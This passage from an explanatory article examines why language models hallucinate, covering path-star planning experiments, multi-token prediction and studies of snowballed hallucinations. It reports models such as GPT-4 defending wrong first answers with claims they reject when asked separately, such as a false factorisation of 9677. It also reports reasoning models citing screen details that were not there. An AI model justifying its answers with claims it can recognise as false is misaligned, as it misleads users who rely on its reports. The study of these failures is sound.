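The chain rule is a theorem, so a perfect predictor of true text certainly never reaches a dead end. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove their upper limits and their constructions with written steps for the kinds of transformer they define. The claim that particular problems lie beyond those limits is still conditional. It depends on TC⁰ differing from NC¹ for the cup game, and on TC⁰ differing from P for linear equations. Lin and colleagues' result depends on NP not being contained in P/poly.

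Complexity theorists widely believe these conjectures, but in October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that another prominent conjecture in the field, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis held that solving logical formulas like the one above takes exponential time in the worst case. The conjecture that Lin and colleagues use still stands, because a method can be faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), expects the new algorithm will never beat existing formula-solving programs in practice.

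A major proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns what one can compute efficiently using only addition and multiplication, also left these conjectures open. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof doesn't separate the corresponding classes for ordinary computation, and that P versus NP is still unsolved. None of the theoretical computer science results in *OpenAI Math* (2026), a list of papers that OpenAI released in October, is about separating TC⁰ from NC¹.

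### Scoring whole texts

Some researchers hoped to get lookahead from a different kind of model. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* attributes poor long-range coherence to choosing one token at a time without lookahead, and turns to energy-based models as a remedy. An energy-based model gives each complete text *y* a single score *R*(*y*), and its probabilities are

P(*y*) = exp(*R*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*R*(*y*′))

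where the sum runs over all possible texts *y*′. Because the score applies to the whole text, a bad ending counts against the opening that led to it.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, proved that every energy-based model over texts of limited length has an exact left-to-right equivalent, and the reverse. Let *r* be the part of the whole-text score that a token *a* earns immediately after a prefix *s*. The left-to-right model must then give that token the score

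*q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s* followed by *a*)

where *V* is the logarithm of the sum of exp(*q*) over all tokens that could come next. Each of those *q* values contains a *V* of its own, so the sum reaches forward to the end of every possible text. For a token that ends the text, *V* drops out.

In the emoji example, suppose each complete answer's score is the logarithm of its probability, and the whole score is given at the end. The value of the opening "No" is then log(0.3 + 0.3) = log 0.6, and the value of "Yes" is log 0.4. Exponentiating these values gives back the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

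Many unlikely falsehoods can also add up in the sum. If "No" has one true ending with weight 1, and "Yes" has 100 false endings with weight 0.001 each, an exact model still generates "Yes" about 9% of the time. Perfect lookahead does not make a model truthful if the scores are wrong or penalise falsehood too lightly.

Converting a left-to-right model into an energy-based one takes work proportional to the vocabulary size times the text length. Converting in the other direction requires summing over all possible continuations, and the work grows exponentially with length. Miranda (2026) explains in *Why Energy-Based Models?* that a left-to-right model normalises over the vocabulary at each token, while an energy-based model normalises once over all texts. For ten tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, the left-to-right model sums about 500,000 terms and the energy-based model about 10⁴⁷.

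Training can avoid the explicit conversion. Blondel and colleagues prove that teacher forcing and the corresponding training of an energy-based model have the same best solution if the models can represent any function. In principle, predicting one token at a time from real text is therefore enough to learn the full value of the future. They tested this on tiny models, with vocabularies small enough and texts short enough to compute every sum exactly. Both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training.

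The guarantee weakens for imperfect models. If no token's score is off by more than ε, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, is at most 2*T*ε for texts of up to *T* tokens. If ε is 0.001 and *T* is 1,000, the bound is 2, which still allows the distributions to differ greatly. Blondel and colleagues also show that some transformer can approximate the ideal scores arbitrarily closely, though the hardness result of Lin and colleagues implies that the required network would be impractically large for some kinds of text.

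The equivalence also applies to later training, in which developers reward a model for whole answers while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour. The ideal result is an energy-based model that scores each answer by adding the reward to the logarithm of the answer's probability before this training. Rewarding whole answers can therefore teach a model to favour openings that lead to good endings, even though it still writes one token at a time.

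Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the left-to-right model has the harder task, because it must estimate the value of all possible continuations from the preceding text alone, whereas an energy-based model can read a finished text in both directions before scoring it. They attribute planning failures to the difficulty of reaching the best solution, not to the teacher-forcing objective itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing creates much of that difficulty, because it shows the model parts of the correct answer that the model should have to work out in advance.

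## Training experiments on tasks that require looking ahead

To test this argument, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle that is easy to solve by starting from the end. They found that language models trained in the standard way guess at the answer. Researchers have since found several ways to train similar models to solve the puzzle, most of which don't change the order in which the models write.

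### Failure in use and failure in training

The argument that errors compound with length assumes a model that predicts each next token well but makes occasional errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a program could still get the right answer from such a model by checking the text and backtracking after an error.

Some failures begin in training. Teacher forcing gives the model the true preceding tokens at each step. If those tokens reveal part of the answer, the model can score well without learning to produce the answer alone. It will then fail on new problems of exactly the same kind, and the mistake can come at the first token.

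### The path-star task

The puzzle is a small map of one-way links. Several arms of equal length lead out from a central node, and the model must write the route from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. This map has two arms:

```
      4 → 9 → 2
    ↗
  7
    ↘
      5 → 1 → 8
```

The model receives the links in random order (4→9, 1→8, 7→5, 9→2, 5→1, 7→4), followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct answer is "7 5 1 8". Labels change from one map to the next, so remembering old routes doesn't help. The only choice is whether to go from 7 to 4 or to 5.

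That decision is easy to make by working back from the goal. The only link into 8 comes from 1, and the only link into 1 comes from 5, which is next to the centre. A model that writes from left to right has to trace this path back internally before it writes the 5.

Bachmann and Nagarajan write G(*d*, *l*) for a map with *d* arms and *l* nodes on each route, counting the centre. The map above is G(2, 4).

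### The Clever Hans cheat and the indecipherable token

During training, the model predicts the third node of the answer from a prefix that already contains "7 5". It can find the link that starts at 5 and copy the other end, which is 1. The same lookup then leads from 1 to 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. More training data would not discourage the lookup because, although it ignores the goal, it always gives the right node during training.

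The lookup fails only for the first node after the centre, since several links leave the centre. Once a model has mastered the cheat, it predicts the later nodes almost perfectly, so they contribute almost nothing to the training loss. What remains is

−log P(5 | map, start, goal)

To reduce this loss on new maps, the model must learn a whole chain of backward steps, and a partly correct chain does not lower the loss. If each of five steps had ten possible operations, only one combination in 100,000 would work, and the loss would not distinguish near misses from the other failures. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this first node the indecipherable token. Their argument for this difficulty is intuitive, without a formal proof.

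### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a recurrent network. The transformers were GPT-Mini, which has 12 layers and was trained from scratch, and GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers and had been pretrained on ordinary text. The recurrent network, Mamba, was also trained from scratch. For each map size, the training set had 200,000 maps with labels drawn from 100 values. The test maps were new but had the same number and length of arms.

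| Map | Random choice of arm | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(2, 5) | 50% | 49.8% | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| G(2, 20) | 50% | 49.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% |
| G(5, 5) | 20% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| G(10, 5) | 10% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| G(20, 5) | 5% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

On maps with up to ten arms, the models fitted their training data perfectly, but on new maps they did no better than choosing an arm at random. With 20 arms, they struggled to fit even the training data.

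To test for the cheat, the researchers supplied a random first node and let the models continue. On maps with up to ten arms, the models followed the arm starting at that node to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When the researchers supplied the correct first node, GPT-Mini completed nearly every route, even on arms 40 nodes long, so errors after the first node explain almost none of the failure.

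Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no program added after training could fix this kind of failure. That seems too strong for this puzzle, because a program could reject any route that ends at the wrong node and ask for another. If the model's guesses were spread evenly over the arms, this would take about *d* attempts on average. But the program would then be doing the looking ahead instead of the model, and in a puzzle with a choice at every step, the number of attempts could grow exponentially with the number of steps.

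### Reversing the path and hiding the prefix

Two changes to the training show where the difficulty lies. In the first, the models learned to write the route backwards, as "8 1 5 7", so they could find each node from the previous one with a single lookup. All three models scored at least 96% on every map with up to ten arms. With 20 arms, GPT-2 large scored 99.9% and the other two scored zero.

The reversed models still wrote one token at a time and could not revise anything, but they wrote the easy steps first. This supports the idea that the order of writing matters, though it also shows that the best order depends on the problem.

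In the second change, the researchers replaced the true answer in the model's input with a row of identical dummy symbols. The model had to predict the whole route from the map alone, so it could not use the cheat. It received the same dummy symbols during testing, so it did not read its own output either.

With the prefix hidden, GPT-2 large scored between 97.8% and 99.9% on maps of size G(2, 5), G(2, 10), G(5, 5) and G(10, 5), but zero on G(2, 20) and G(20, 5). GPT-Mini solved only G(2, 5), and Mamba solved none. In most failures, the models could not fit even the training maps, probably because the task was too hard to learn without a shortcut. On G(5, 5), GPT-2 large learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests it found the backward solution.

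A further experiment tested whether the first node was hard to learn even without the cheat. GPT-2 large, trained to predict only that node, again did no better than chance. The cheat therefore seems to do harm by making the later nodes useless as training signal.

The researchers also tried three-digit addition, where it is natural to start with the last digits because of carrying. Hiding the prefix let a small transformer learn from fewer examples than standard training, and reversing the digits helped slightly more.

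### From wrong arms to false sentences

A model that picks an arm at random and follows it with high confidence to the wrong end fits the second premise of the left-to-right explanation, because it chooses its first token without adequately considering where the text can go from there. Every later step is locally correct, since each link it writes is on the map.

Something similar could happen when an answer begins with "yes" or "no". In the training text, the reasons that follow may be easy to predict from that first word. A model could then learn to write reasons that fit either answer without learning how to reach the right one.

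Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar conjecture about stories. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex, and a later scene reveals that Bob was a double agent. An author has to decide that Bob is a double agent before writing the betrayal. A model trained with teacher forcing could learn to explain a betrayal that is already in the prefix without learning to plan one. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text.

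The path-star task gives a model everything it needs in the prompt, so missing knowledge cannot explain an error. This makes the task a clean test of lookahead, but it also excludes missing knowledge as a cause of hallucination, which is a common one outside the task. The models tested are small by current standards, and a later section covers evidence that much larger models do plan ahead.

### When standard training succeeds

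Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the failure depends on narrow details of the task. He trained small eight-layer transformers on 100 million newly generated maps, instead of reusing a fixed set of 200,000. Standard training still failed on a map with only nine nodes. But several modest changes made small maps learnable:

- masking or randomly replacing some of the true tokens in the prefix
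- training on certain branching trees and testing on stars
- asking for routes to any node on an arm, not only the last
- mixing arms of different lengths in the training set

Mixing arm lengths is especially informative because it leaves the cheat available. On a very short arm, the first node is only one step back from the goal, so the model can learn that step on its own. Slightly longer arms then require one more step of the same kind. Frydenlund argues that models need these smaller versions of the problem, and that the original task lacks them because the goal is always at the same distance. He expects the failure to be weaker, or absent, in more complex tasks. Ordinary text contains both short and long inferences, which gives some support to that view.

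Frydenlund tested maps with at most five arms and 15 nodes per arm, and each of his methods began to fail as the maps grew. Standard training can therefore teach some lookahead, but these experiments don't show that it teaches enough for long problems.

Frydenlund also questions whether the puzzle tests planning. In one experiment, the models first had to list the first and last node of every arm in pairs. They could identify the first and last nodes and sort the list, but they usually could not match each first node to its last node. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is tracing an arm, which involves no choices. This distinction makes little practical difference for hallucination, because a model that cannot trace an arm internally cannot tell where its first token will lead.

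Standard training does much better when the map is in the model's parameters instead of the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) used one fixed map per experiment and taught the model each link separately, in both directions. They also taught it the routes to 75% of the arm ends and tested it on the rest. The prompt contained only the goal. On maps with as many as 50,000 nodes, transformers and Mamba models chose the first node with up to 100% accuracy. They could do so even when route training covered only that first node, the condition under which GPT-2 large had failed.

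While memorising the links, the models had learned similar internal vectors for nodes on the same arm. A model could then choose the first step by finding the neighbour of the centre whose vector was most like the goal's. This replaced a chain of up to ten steps with one comparison.

A model's factual knowledge is also stored in its parameters, so answering factual questions may be more like the task with the memorised map than the one with the map in the prompt. On subjects it has learned well, a model may be able to judge where the opening of an answer leads without searching. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that such memory is approximate and may produce false associations. Hallucinations caused by these associations would not depend on the order in which the model writes.

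### Training models to predict further ahead

Other researchers have changed the training objective. In multi-token prediction, the model has *k* output heads (final components that produce probabilities), each of which predicts a token at a different distance. At position *t*, the loss is

−(1/*k*) Σₘ log Pₘ(*x*ₜ₊ₘ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), for *m* = 1 to *k*

With *k* = 1, this is standard training. With *k* = 2, the second head has to predict the node after next without having the next one as input, so a single lookup is no longer enough. After training, the model can use the first head alone to generate text one token at a time, as before. Any improvement in its answers then comes from what it learned rather than from a new way of generating text. DeepSeek used a version of this objective to train its V3 model.

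Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, argue that predicting distant tokens exactly is too hard to be useful for training. Their method, token-order prediction, instead trains the model to rank tokens by how soon they will appear. They compared the objectives on path-star maps, using 300,000 training maps and 30 possible labels.

| Training objective | G(3, 3) | G(3, 5) | G(5, 3) | G(5, 5) |
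|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 33.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Next two tokens | 100% | 59.0% | 19.6% | 0.1% |
| Next four tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Next four tokens, DeepSeek's version | 100% | 33.6% | 100% | 19.3% |
| Token order | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Predicting more tokens helped, but even predicting four did not solve G(5, 5), which has only 21 nodes. Only token-order prediction solved all four maps.

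*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) adds a second network that encodes the end of a text, and trains the model to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. On a path-star map, this directly trains the model to trace the path backward from the goal.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. That state contains information about later tokens, so training passes information about the future back to earlier positions. With the original 200,000 maps and 100 labels, the paper's models solved close to 100% of G(2, 10), G(5, 5) and G(7, 7). The belief state transformer solved the first two but began to fail on G(7, 7), a map of 43 nodes. Its published results were better but came from an easier test with 50 labels and a constant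 supply of new maps.

Researchers have also tried diffusion models on variants of the task, for example in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026). A later section covers these models.

### How multi-token prediction leads a model to work backwards

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, analysed why an extra prediction helps. On G(2, 5), a model trained to predict two tokens reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training maps, while a model trained the standard way stayed at 50% however much data they used.

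Blocking the cheat only partly explains the advantage of multi-token prediction. Huang and colleagues also tested binary trees, where the route branches at every step and a lookup cannot identify the next node. Standard training improved with more data on these trees, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

To find the mechanism, they studied a simplified transformer with two layers on a map with two arms of three nodes. One of their examples has the arms 3→7→2 and 3→6→0. The prompt lists the links as pairs, then gives the goal and the start:

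3 7, 6 0, 7 2, 3 6, 0, 3

The model must first write 6, the node between 3 and 0. A model trained with multi-token prediction learns to find it as follows.

1. In the first layer, the last position looks one place back and copies the goal, 0. The 0 in the list of links also looks one place back and copies 6.
2. In the second layer, the last position looks for the 0 in the list of links and reads the 6 stored there.

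The extra head predicts the token after next, which on this map is the goal. It reads directly from the first layer, and the goal is always one place before the end of the prompt, so training on this prediction teaches the first layer the simple step of copying the token one place back. The second layer then only has to learn to match the goal with its entry in the list.

In standard training, the first layer receives its signal only through the second layer, which initially averages over all positions. The model has to predict 6, but the position before the end of the prompt holds 0. Training therefore pushes the first layer away from attending to the previous position, a step the solution requires, even though the network can represent that solution.

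Huang and colleagues prove these results for the simplified network, assuming that the layers learn one after the other. The proof also relies on the goal being both the last item before the start and the token after next, and neither condition holds in general. It does not explain why predicting two tokens still worked on G(2, 5), where the token after next is a node partway along the arm. However, the researchers found similar backward patterns in an eight-layer transformer trained on G(5, 5).

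They also tested logical formulas like those in the previous section. Standard training solved 10.4% of the test problems, while predicting seven tokens solved 87.5%. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, the gain was much smaller, from 60.3% to 64.9%.

### False equations and trivia questions

Countdown is also one of the closest parallels to hallucination in these experiments. Teoh and colleagues give the example of reaching 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50. One solution is 90 × 8 = 720, then 50 − 20 = 30, then 720 ÷ 30 = 24. A poor first equation can make the target unreachable, but this becomes clear to the model only at the end.

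Most of the arithmetic errors occurred in the last equation. Teoh and colleagues infer that models that had chosen badly earlier wrote a false equation to reach the required number. When each method predicted only one step ahead, the final equation was true in 54.8% of answers with next-latent prediction and 42.3% with the next best method. These figures match the methods' overall success rates, so nearly every failed answer must have ended in a false equation.

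This is close to the dead end in the third and fourth premises. The models usually got the earlier equations right, so a general inability to calculate probably doesn't explain the false ones. They had presumably learned from solved puzzles, which would not have taught them to stop and admit failure. Better lookahead reduced the number of false equations, but almost half of the answers still ended in a false equation. Training on examples that admit failure might also have reduced the number, without improving lookahead.

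None of these studies counted false statements in ordinary prose. Zuhri and colleagues ran the closest test of factual accuracy. They trained language models of three sizes on educational web text and asked them trivia questions without access to documents. The table shows the percentage of exact answers on TriviaQA, a standard set of such questions.

| Training objective | 340 million parameters | 1.8 billion | 7 billion |
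|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 4.9% | 11.9% | 24.3% |
| Next four tokens | 2.6% | 16.0% | 23.4% |
| Next four tokens, DeepSeek's version | 0.9% | 12.1% | 18.5% |
| Token order | 4.4% | 18.9% | 30.9% |

Token-order prediction clearly outperformed standard training at the two larger sizes, but multi-token prediction had no consistent advantage. On a second benchmark, Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter models scored 7.3% with standard training and 7.7% with token-order prediction. Zuhri and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of method and size, so chance may explain some of the differences.

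Even the large gain on TriviaQA is weak evidence about commitment. The answers are usually a few words long, so a bad opening has little chance to force a false ending. The gain may instead come from the models learning more facts from the same text. The scores also count both wrong answers and admissions of ignorance as failures, so they do not measure how often a model hallucinates.

Teoh and colleagues found smaller effects in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Across a set of language benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, standard training averaged 58.8%. Next-latent prediction also averaged 58.8% when it predicted one step ahead, and 59.2% when it predicted two.

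## Experiments in which models defend their own wrong first answer

The models that ended Countdown puzzles with false equations were small ones trained for research, but some of the most widely used chatbots of 2023 did something similar. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) describes models that gave a wrong answer in their first word and then defended it with a false claim. The models usually rejected that claim when the researchers asked about it separately. Zhang and colleagues call such a claim a snowballed hallucination. Their study first appeared in May 2023, so its models are now several generations old, but later experiments build on it.

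### Three sets of yes/no questions

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 questions and put them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B-chat, using greedy choice.

| Set | Question | Correct answer | False claim that would support the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Is this number (a prime between 1,000 and 20,000) prime? | Yes | A factorisation |
| Senators | Was there ever a US senator who represented this state and attended this college? | No | A senator who did both |
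| Flights | Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, is there a route from this city to that one? | No | A flight that is not on the list |

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested models on questions expected to need more sequential steps than a model can carry out in one pass. The models tried to answer in one pass anyway. The first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time for GPT-4 and 98.40% for GPT-3.5. After a wrong answer, the models always went on to justify it.

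The researchers then extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation.

| Model | Wrong on flights | Wrong on primes | Wrong on senators | Average | False claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% | 60.1% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 83.4% | 87% |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 97.4% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 66.7% | 94% |

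The last column averages over the three sets, but the results varied between them. GPT-3.5 rejected 97% of its invented flight routes but only 37% of its false factorisations.

A false claim counts as snowballed only if the model rejects it in a new conversation. GPT-4 named Willis Smith as a North Carolina senator who had attended Dartmouth College. Smith never attended Dartmouth, but GPT-4 repeated the claim when asked about it separately, so this was an ordinary factual error, not a snowballed one.

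### Why 9677 = 13 × 745

In the study's best-known example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said no.

9677 is prime, so once GPT-4 had written that it was not, any factorisation it gave to support that answer would be false. The only honest way to continue was to retract the answer. Instead, GPT-4 offered 13 × 745, which is wrong but plausible, since 9677 divided by 13 is about 744.4.

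GPT-4 also made up facts to support its wrong answers in the other question sets. Asked for a route from city F to city I, it listed real flights from F to H to K and from G to B to I, and invented a flight from K to G to connect them. As an example of a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it named John P. Hale. It correctly wrote that Hale had graduated from Bowdoin College, but falsely added that he later attended Pennsylvania's law school. In a new conversation, it listed only Bowdoin and wrote that Pennsylvania was not his alma mater.

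### Answering first and reasoning first

Zhang and colleagues next added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, which usually makes a model write its reasoning before its answer.

| Model | Average error, original prompt | Average error, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.1% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4 | 83.4% | 3.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 66.7% | 66.9% |

Both OpenAI models answered every senator question correctly with the new prompt. LLaMA2 also improved on senators, but its error rate on primes rose from 50% to 73%, so reasoning before answering evidently helps only a model that reasons well enough.

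The prompt made errors much rarer in the OpenAI models, but when the models did err, they still usually supported the error with a claim they could recognise as false. GPT-4 did this in 55 of its 58 errors across the three sets. Snowballing also occurred within the reasoning. GPT-3.5 wrote that there were "three options" for leaving city E, when there were two. It then listed three, the last of which was an invented flight that it could reject when asked about it separately.

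The improvement was also fragile. When the researchers put three problems into each question, such as asking about three numbers at once, GPT-4's average error rate with the step-by-step prompt was 57%. Having three chances to make a mistake explains only part of the rise. At GPT-4's earlier error rate of 7.4% on single primes, about 21% of triples should contain an error, but 70% did. Zhang and colleagues found in the outputs that the models were again committing to answers early.

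Temperature made little difference to GPT-4's average error rate, which was 83% with greedy decoding and about 82% at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Random sampling therefore does not explain these errors, since the wrong first word was usually the model's most probable choice.

### One correct answer per set

Zhang and colleagues gave every question in a set the same correct answer so that each error would come with a claim they could check. This makes the error rates hard to interpret. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, but GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time, so it must have been biased towards the wrong answer.

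The lean toward "No" on the prime questions has a simple explanation. About 89% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are not prime, so "No" is a sensible guess for a model that cannot test a number in one pass. When Zhang and colleagues reran their questions in March 2024, GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 primes wrong. A model that always said "No" would have gotten all 500 wrong. Including some composite numbers would have shown whether GPT-4 was simply answering "No" regardless of the number.

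The same bias toward "No" could inflate the recognition figure. The correct reply to "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" is also "No", so a model that said "No" to everything would seem to hallucinate about every prime and then recognise every error. The flight questions avoid this problem because the wrong answer is "Yes" and the correct reply to the follow-up question is "No". GPT-4 rejected 94% of its invented routes. Snowballing is therefore real, but the 83% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4 would fail on a balanced set of questions.

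A current model that reasons before answering would probably do far better on the original questions, since adding one sentence to the prompt was enough for GPT-4 to answer nearly all of them correctly. The later experiments described here use other tasks.

### Recognising an error later and knowing it at the time

The follow-up questions are also much easier than the original ones. Showing that 9677 is prime by trial division takes 25 divisions, one for each prime below 100, whereas rejecting 13 as a factor takes only one. GPT-4 could therefore know that 13 does not divide 9677 and still be unable to tell whether 9677 is prime. Its later "no" shows that it could have avoided the false factorisation.

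A model's answers to separate questions may overstate what it had available while writing. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked three small open models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton, that the same model contradicted when asked separately where the person was born. They then let the model continue writing after its answer. Llama-3.1-8B took back 26% of these wrong answers on one question set and 15% on another. The other two models took back between 1.5% and 13%.

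To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state and estimates whether the model treats an answer as correct. The probe, trained on unrelated trivia, was poor at separating the models' right answers from their wrong ones but good at predicting which answers they would retract. The models mostly seem to have represented their wrong answers as true while writing them, even though they could produce the contradicting fact on request. When Yang and Jia shifted the internal state towards "incorrect", the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers, right and wrong.

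In snowballing, the model has stored the contradicting fact, but the question it is answering did not prompt it to use that fact, so it is misleading to say that "the model knew better".

### The same error in two places

A model might also let an error stand because the error is in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. In the simplest case the error was "The answer is 3", in response to a question about 1 + 1. Tsui's measure of the difference is

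blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the error in the user's message)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was the user's and 20% of the time when the error was its own, its blind spot would be 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

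Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own reply. It recovered from 79.3% when "Wait" was added, and from 89.4% in its reasoning mode. Zhang and colleagues had suspected that models rarely retract errors because finished texts don't include their authors' revisions, and Tsui's count of correction words fits that idea. The typical example in several standard fine-tuning datasets contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example in two large reasoning datasets contained between 30 and 170.

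Tsui planted these errors, so the 64.5% does not measure how often models miss their own. Of the errors that models had made naturally and not corrected, they corrected 4.3% to 10.8% when the error was moved into the user's message. This range is a lower bound on the share of errors a model could have caught, and it is far below the 67% to 94% in the snowballing study, where researchers asked the model whether one specific claim was true. In the remaining cases, the model may have lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to notice the error.

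### Errors in the context

A model's earlier mistakes can lead to new ones even when it has no claim to defend. Sinha and colleagues found this by planting errors in a running-total task. They scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error carried forward did not count as a new one. They suggest that this is the downside of learning from examples in a prompt, because a history full of mistakes makes another mistake a likely continuation.

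The researchers offer two possible reasons why Qwen3's reasoning models did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing a pattern. The models also reasoned afresh on each turn, without seeing their earlier reasoning, and the reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the context also helped a non-reasoning model. Telling models to recheck their totals worked less well, partly because they made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

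False context also misleads models when they did not write it themselves. *PHRBench* (2026) gave 18 models science and coding questions with background information that was either true or false. False background lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Its answers averaged about 45 tokens, which left little room for checking. Snowballing may therefore be partly a general tendency to build on whatever the context contains.

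Models also build on earlier errors when several work in sequence. Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), planted 346 errors in a chain of four AI agents that produced financial analyses, each working from the previous agent's output. A false figure went into a calculation, then a sentence, then an approved conclusion. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. Checking at every handoff left 16.2% of errors uncorrected, compared with 58.4% when the same checking tools ran only at the end.

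### False first steps

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, try to explain why the opening of an answer might be its weakest part. Blondel and colleagues had proved that next-token training can in principle teach a model to plan whole texts, yet models in use seem to plan only a short way ahead. Yan and colleagues treat a model as inferring a whole response *s* from its context *I*, using Bayes' rule:

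P(*s* | *I*) ∝ P(*I* | *s*) · P(*s*)

The prior, P(*s*), reflects which responses are common for that kind of task. The likelihood, P(*I* | *s*), measures how well a response fits this context. Yan and colleagues argue that text written by people differs slightly from text the model would write itself. Many responses therefore seem to fit a user's prompt about equally well, and the prior dominates. As the model's own words accumulate, the context becomes more familiar, the likelihood favours fewer responses and the plan becomes stable. An answer should therefore start out biased towards what is typical and become more accurate as it continues.

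In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of British adults. The researchers used regression to predict later guesses from the model's internal state. Predictions were much less accurate for guesses further ahead, which fits short-range planning. But predictions eight tokens ahead, or about three guesses, became more accurate as the list grew. By the end, the internal state explained nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and close to all of it in Qwen's. This fits the account, though greedy decoding can also settle into repetitive patterns, which would make later numbers easier to predict without any planning.

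The second experiment had a correct answer. The models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and had to continue the list. They then saw only the 64 numbers they had written and had to continue that list. The table shows the average first number Llama wrote in each case.

| True mean | After numbers from the real distribution | After Llama's own numbers |
|---|---|---|
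| 50 | 43.7 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 9.4 |
| 0 | −9.6 | −2.7 |
| −10 | −14.5 | −14.3 |
| −30 | −31.8 | −34.3 |
| −50 | −47.7 | −49.8 |

Llama often started too low and then moved back towards the true mean, as the account predicts. Its start was much better with its own numbers as context than with human-written context at means of 50, 10 and 0, but worse at 30 and −30. Qwen showed no statistically significant difference between the two contexts at any mean. The evidence for a poor first step is therefore stronger than the evidence that human-written context causes it.

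Yan and colleagues did not test ordinary prose, where recovering from an error is harder. In a list of random numbers, a bad first number does little harm because the next one can be right without contradicting it. But a model that has wrongly written "No, 9677 is not prime" must retract that statement to give the correct answer.

### Early mistakes in recent reasoning models

Models that reason before answering avoid committing to an answer in their first word, but they can still commit early in their reasoning. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied models solving interactive CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. They examined all 293 failed attempts by three open models, Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8, in one round of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the attempts, and one of the researchers agreed with 92% of the labels in a sample of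 50.

In 68% of the failures, the decisive mistake appeared within the first two steps. The model questioned that mistake at least once in 89% of the attempts, but abandoned it in only 7.5%. In 74%, the model reported a detail that supported its mistaken view but was not on the screen. In 58 attempts, the model worked out all or most of the correct solution, but in 36 of those it went back to its first idea. One model worked out where a falling block would land, then submitted the square it had chosen earlier.

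These figures cover only failed attempts, not those in which a model noticed its mistake and solved the puzzle, so the 7.5% is a poor measure of how often reasoning corrects errors overall. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that longer reasoning gives models more chances both to make errors and to correct them.

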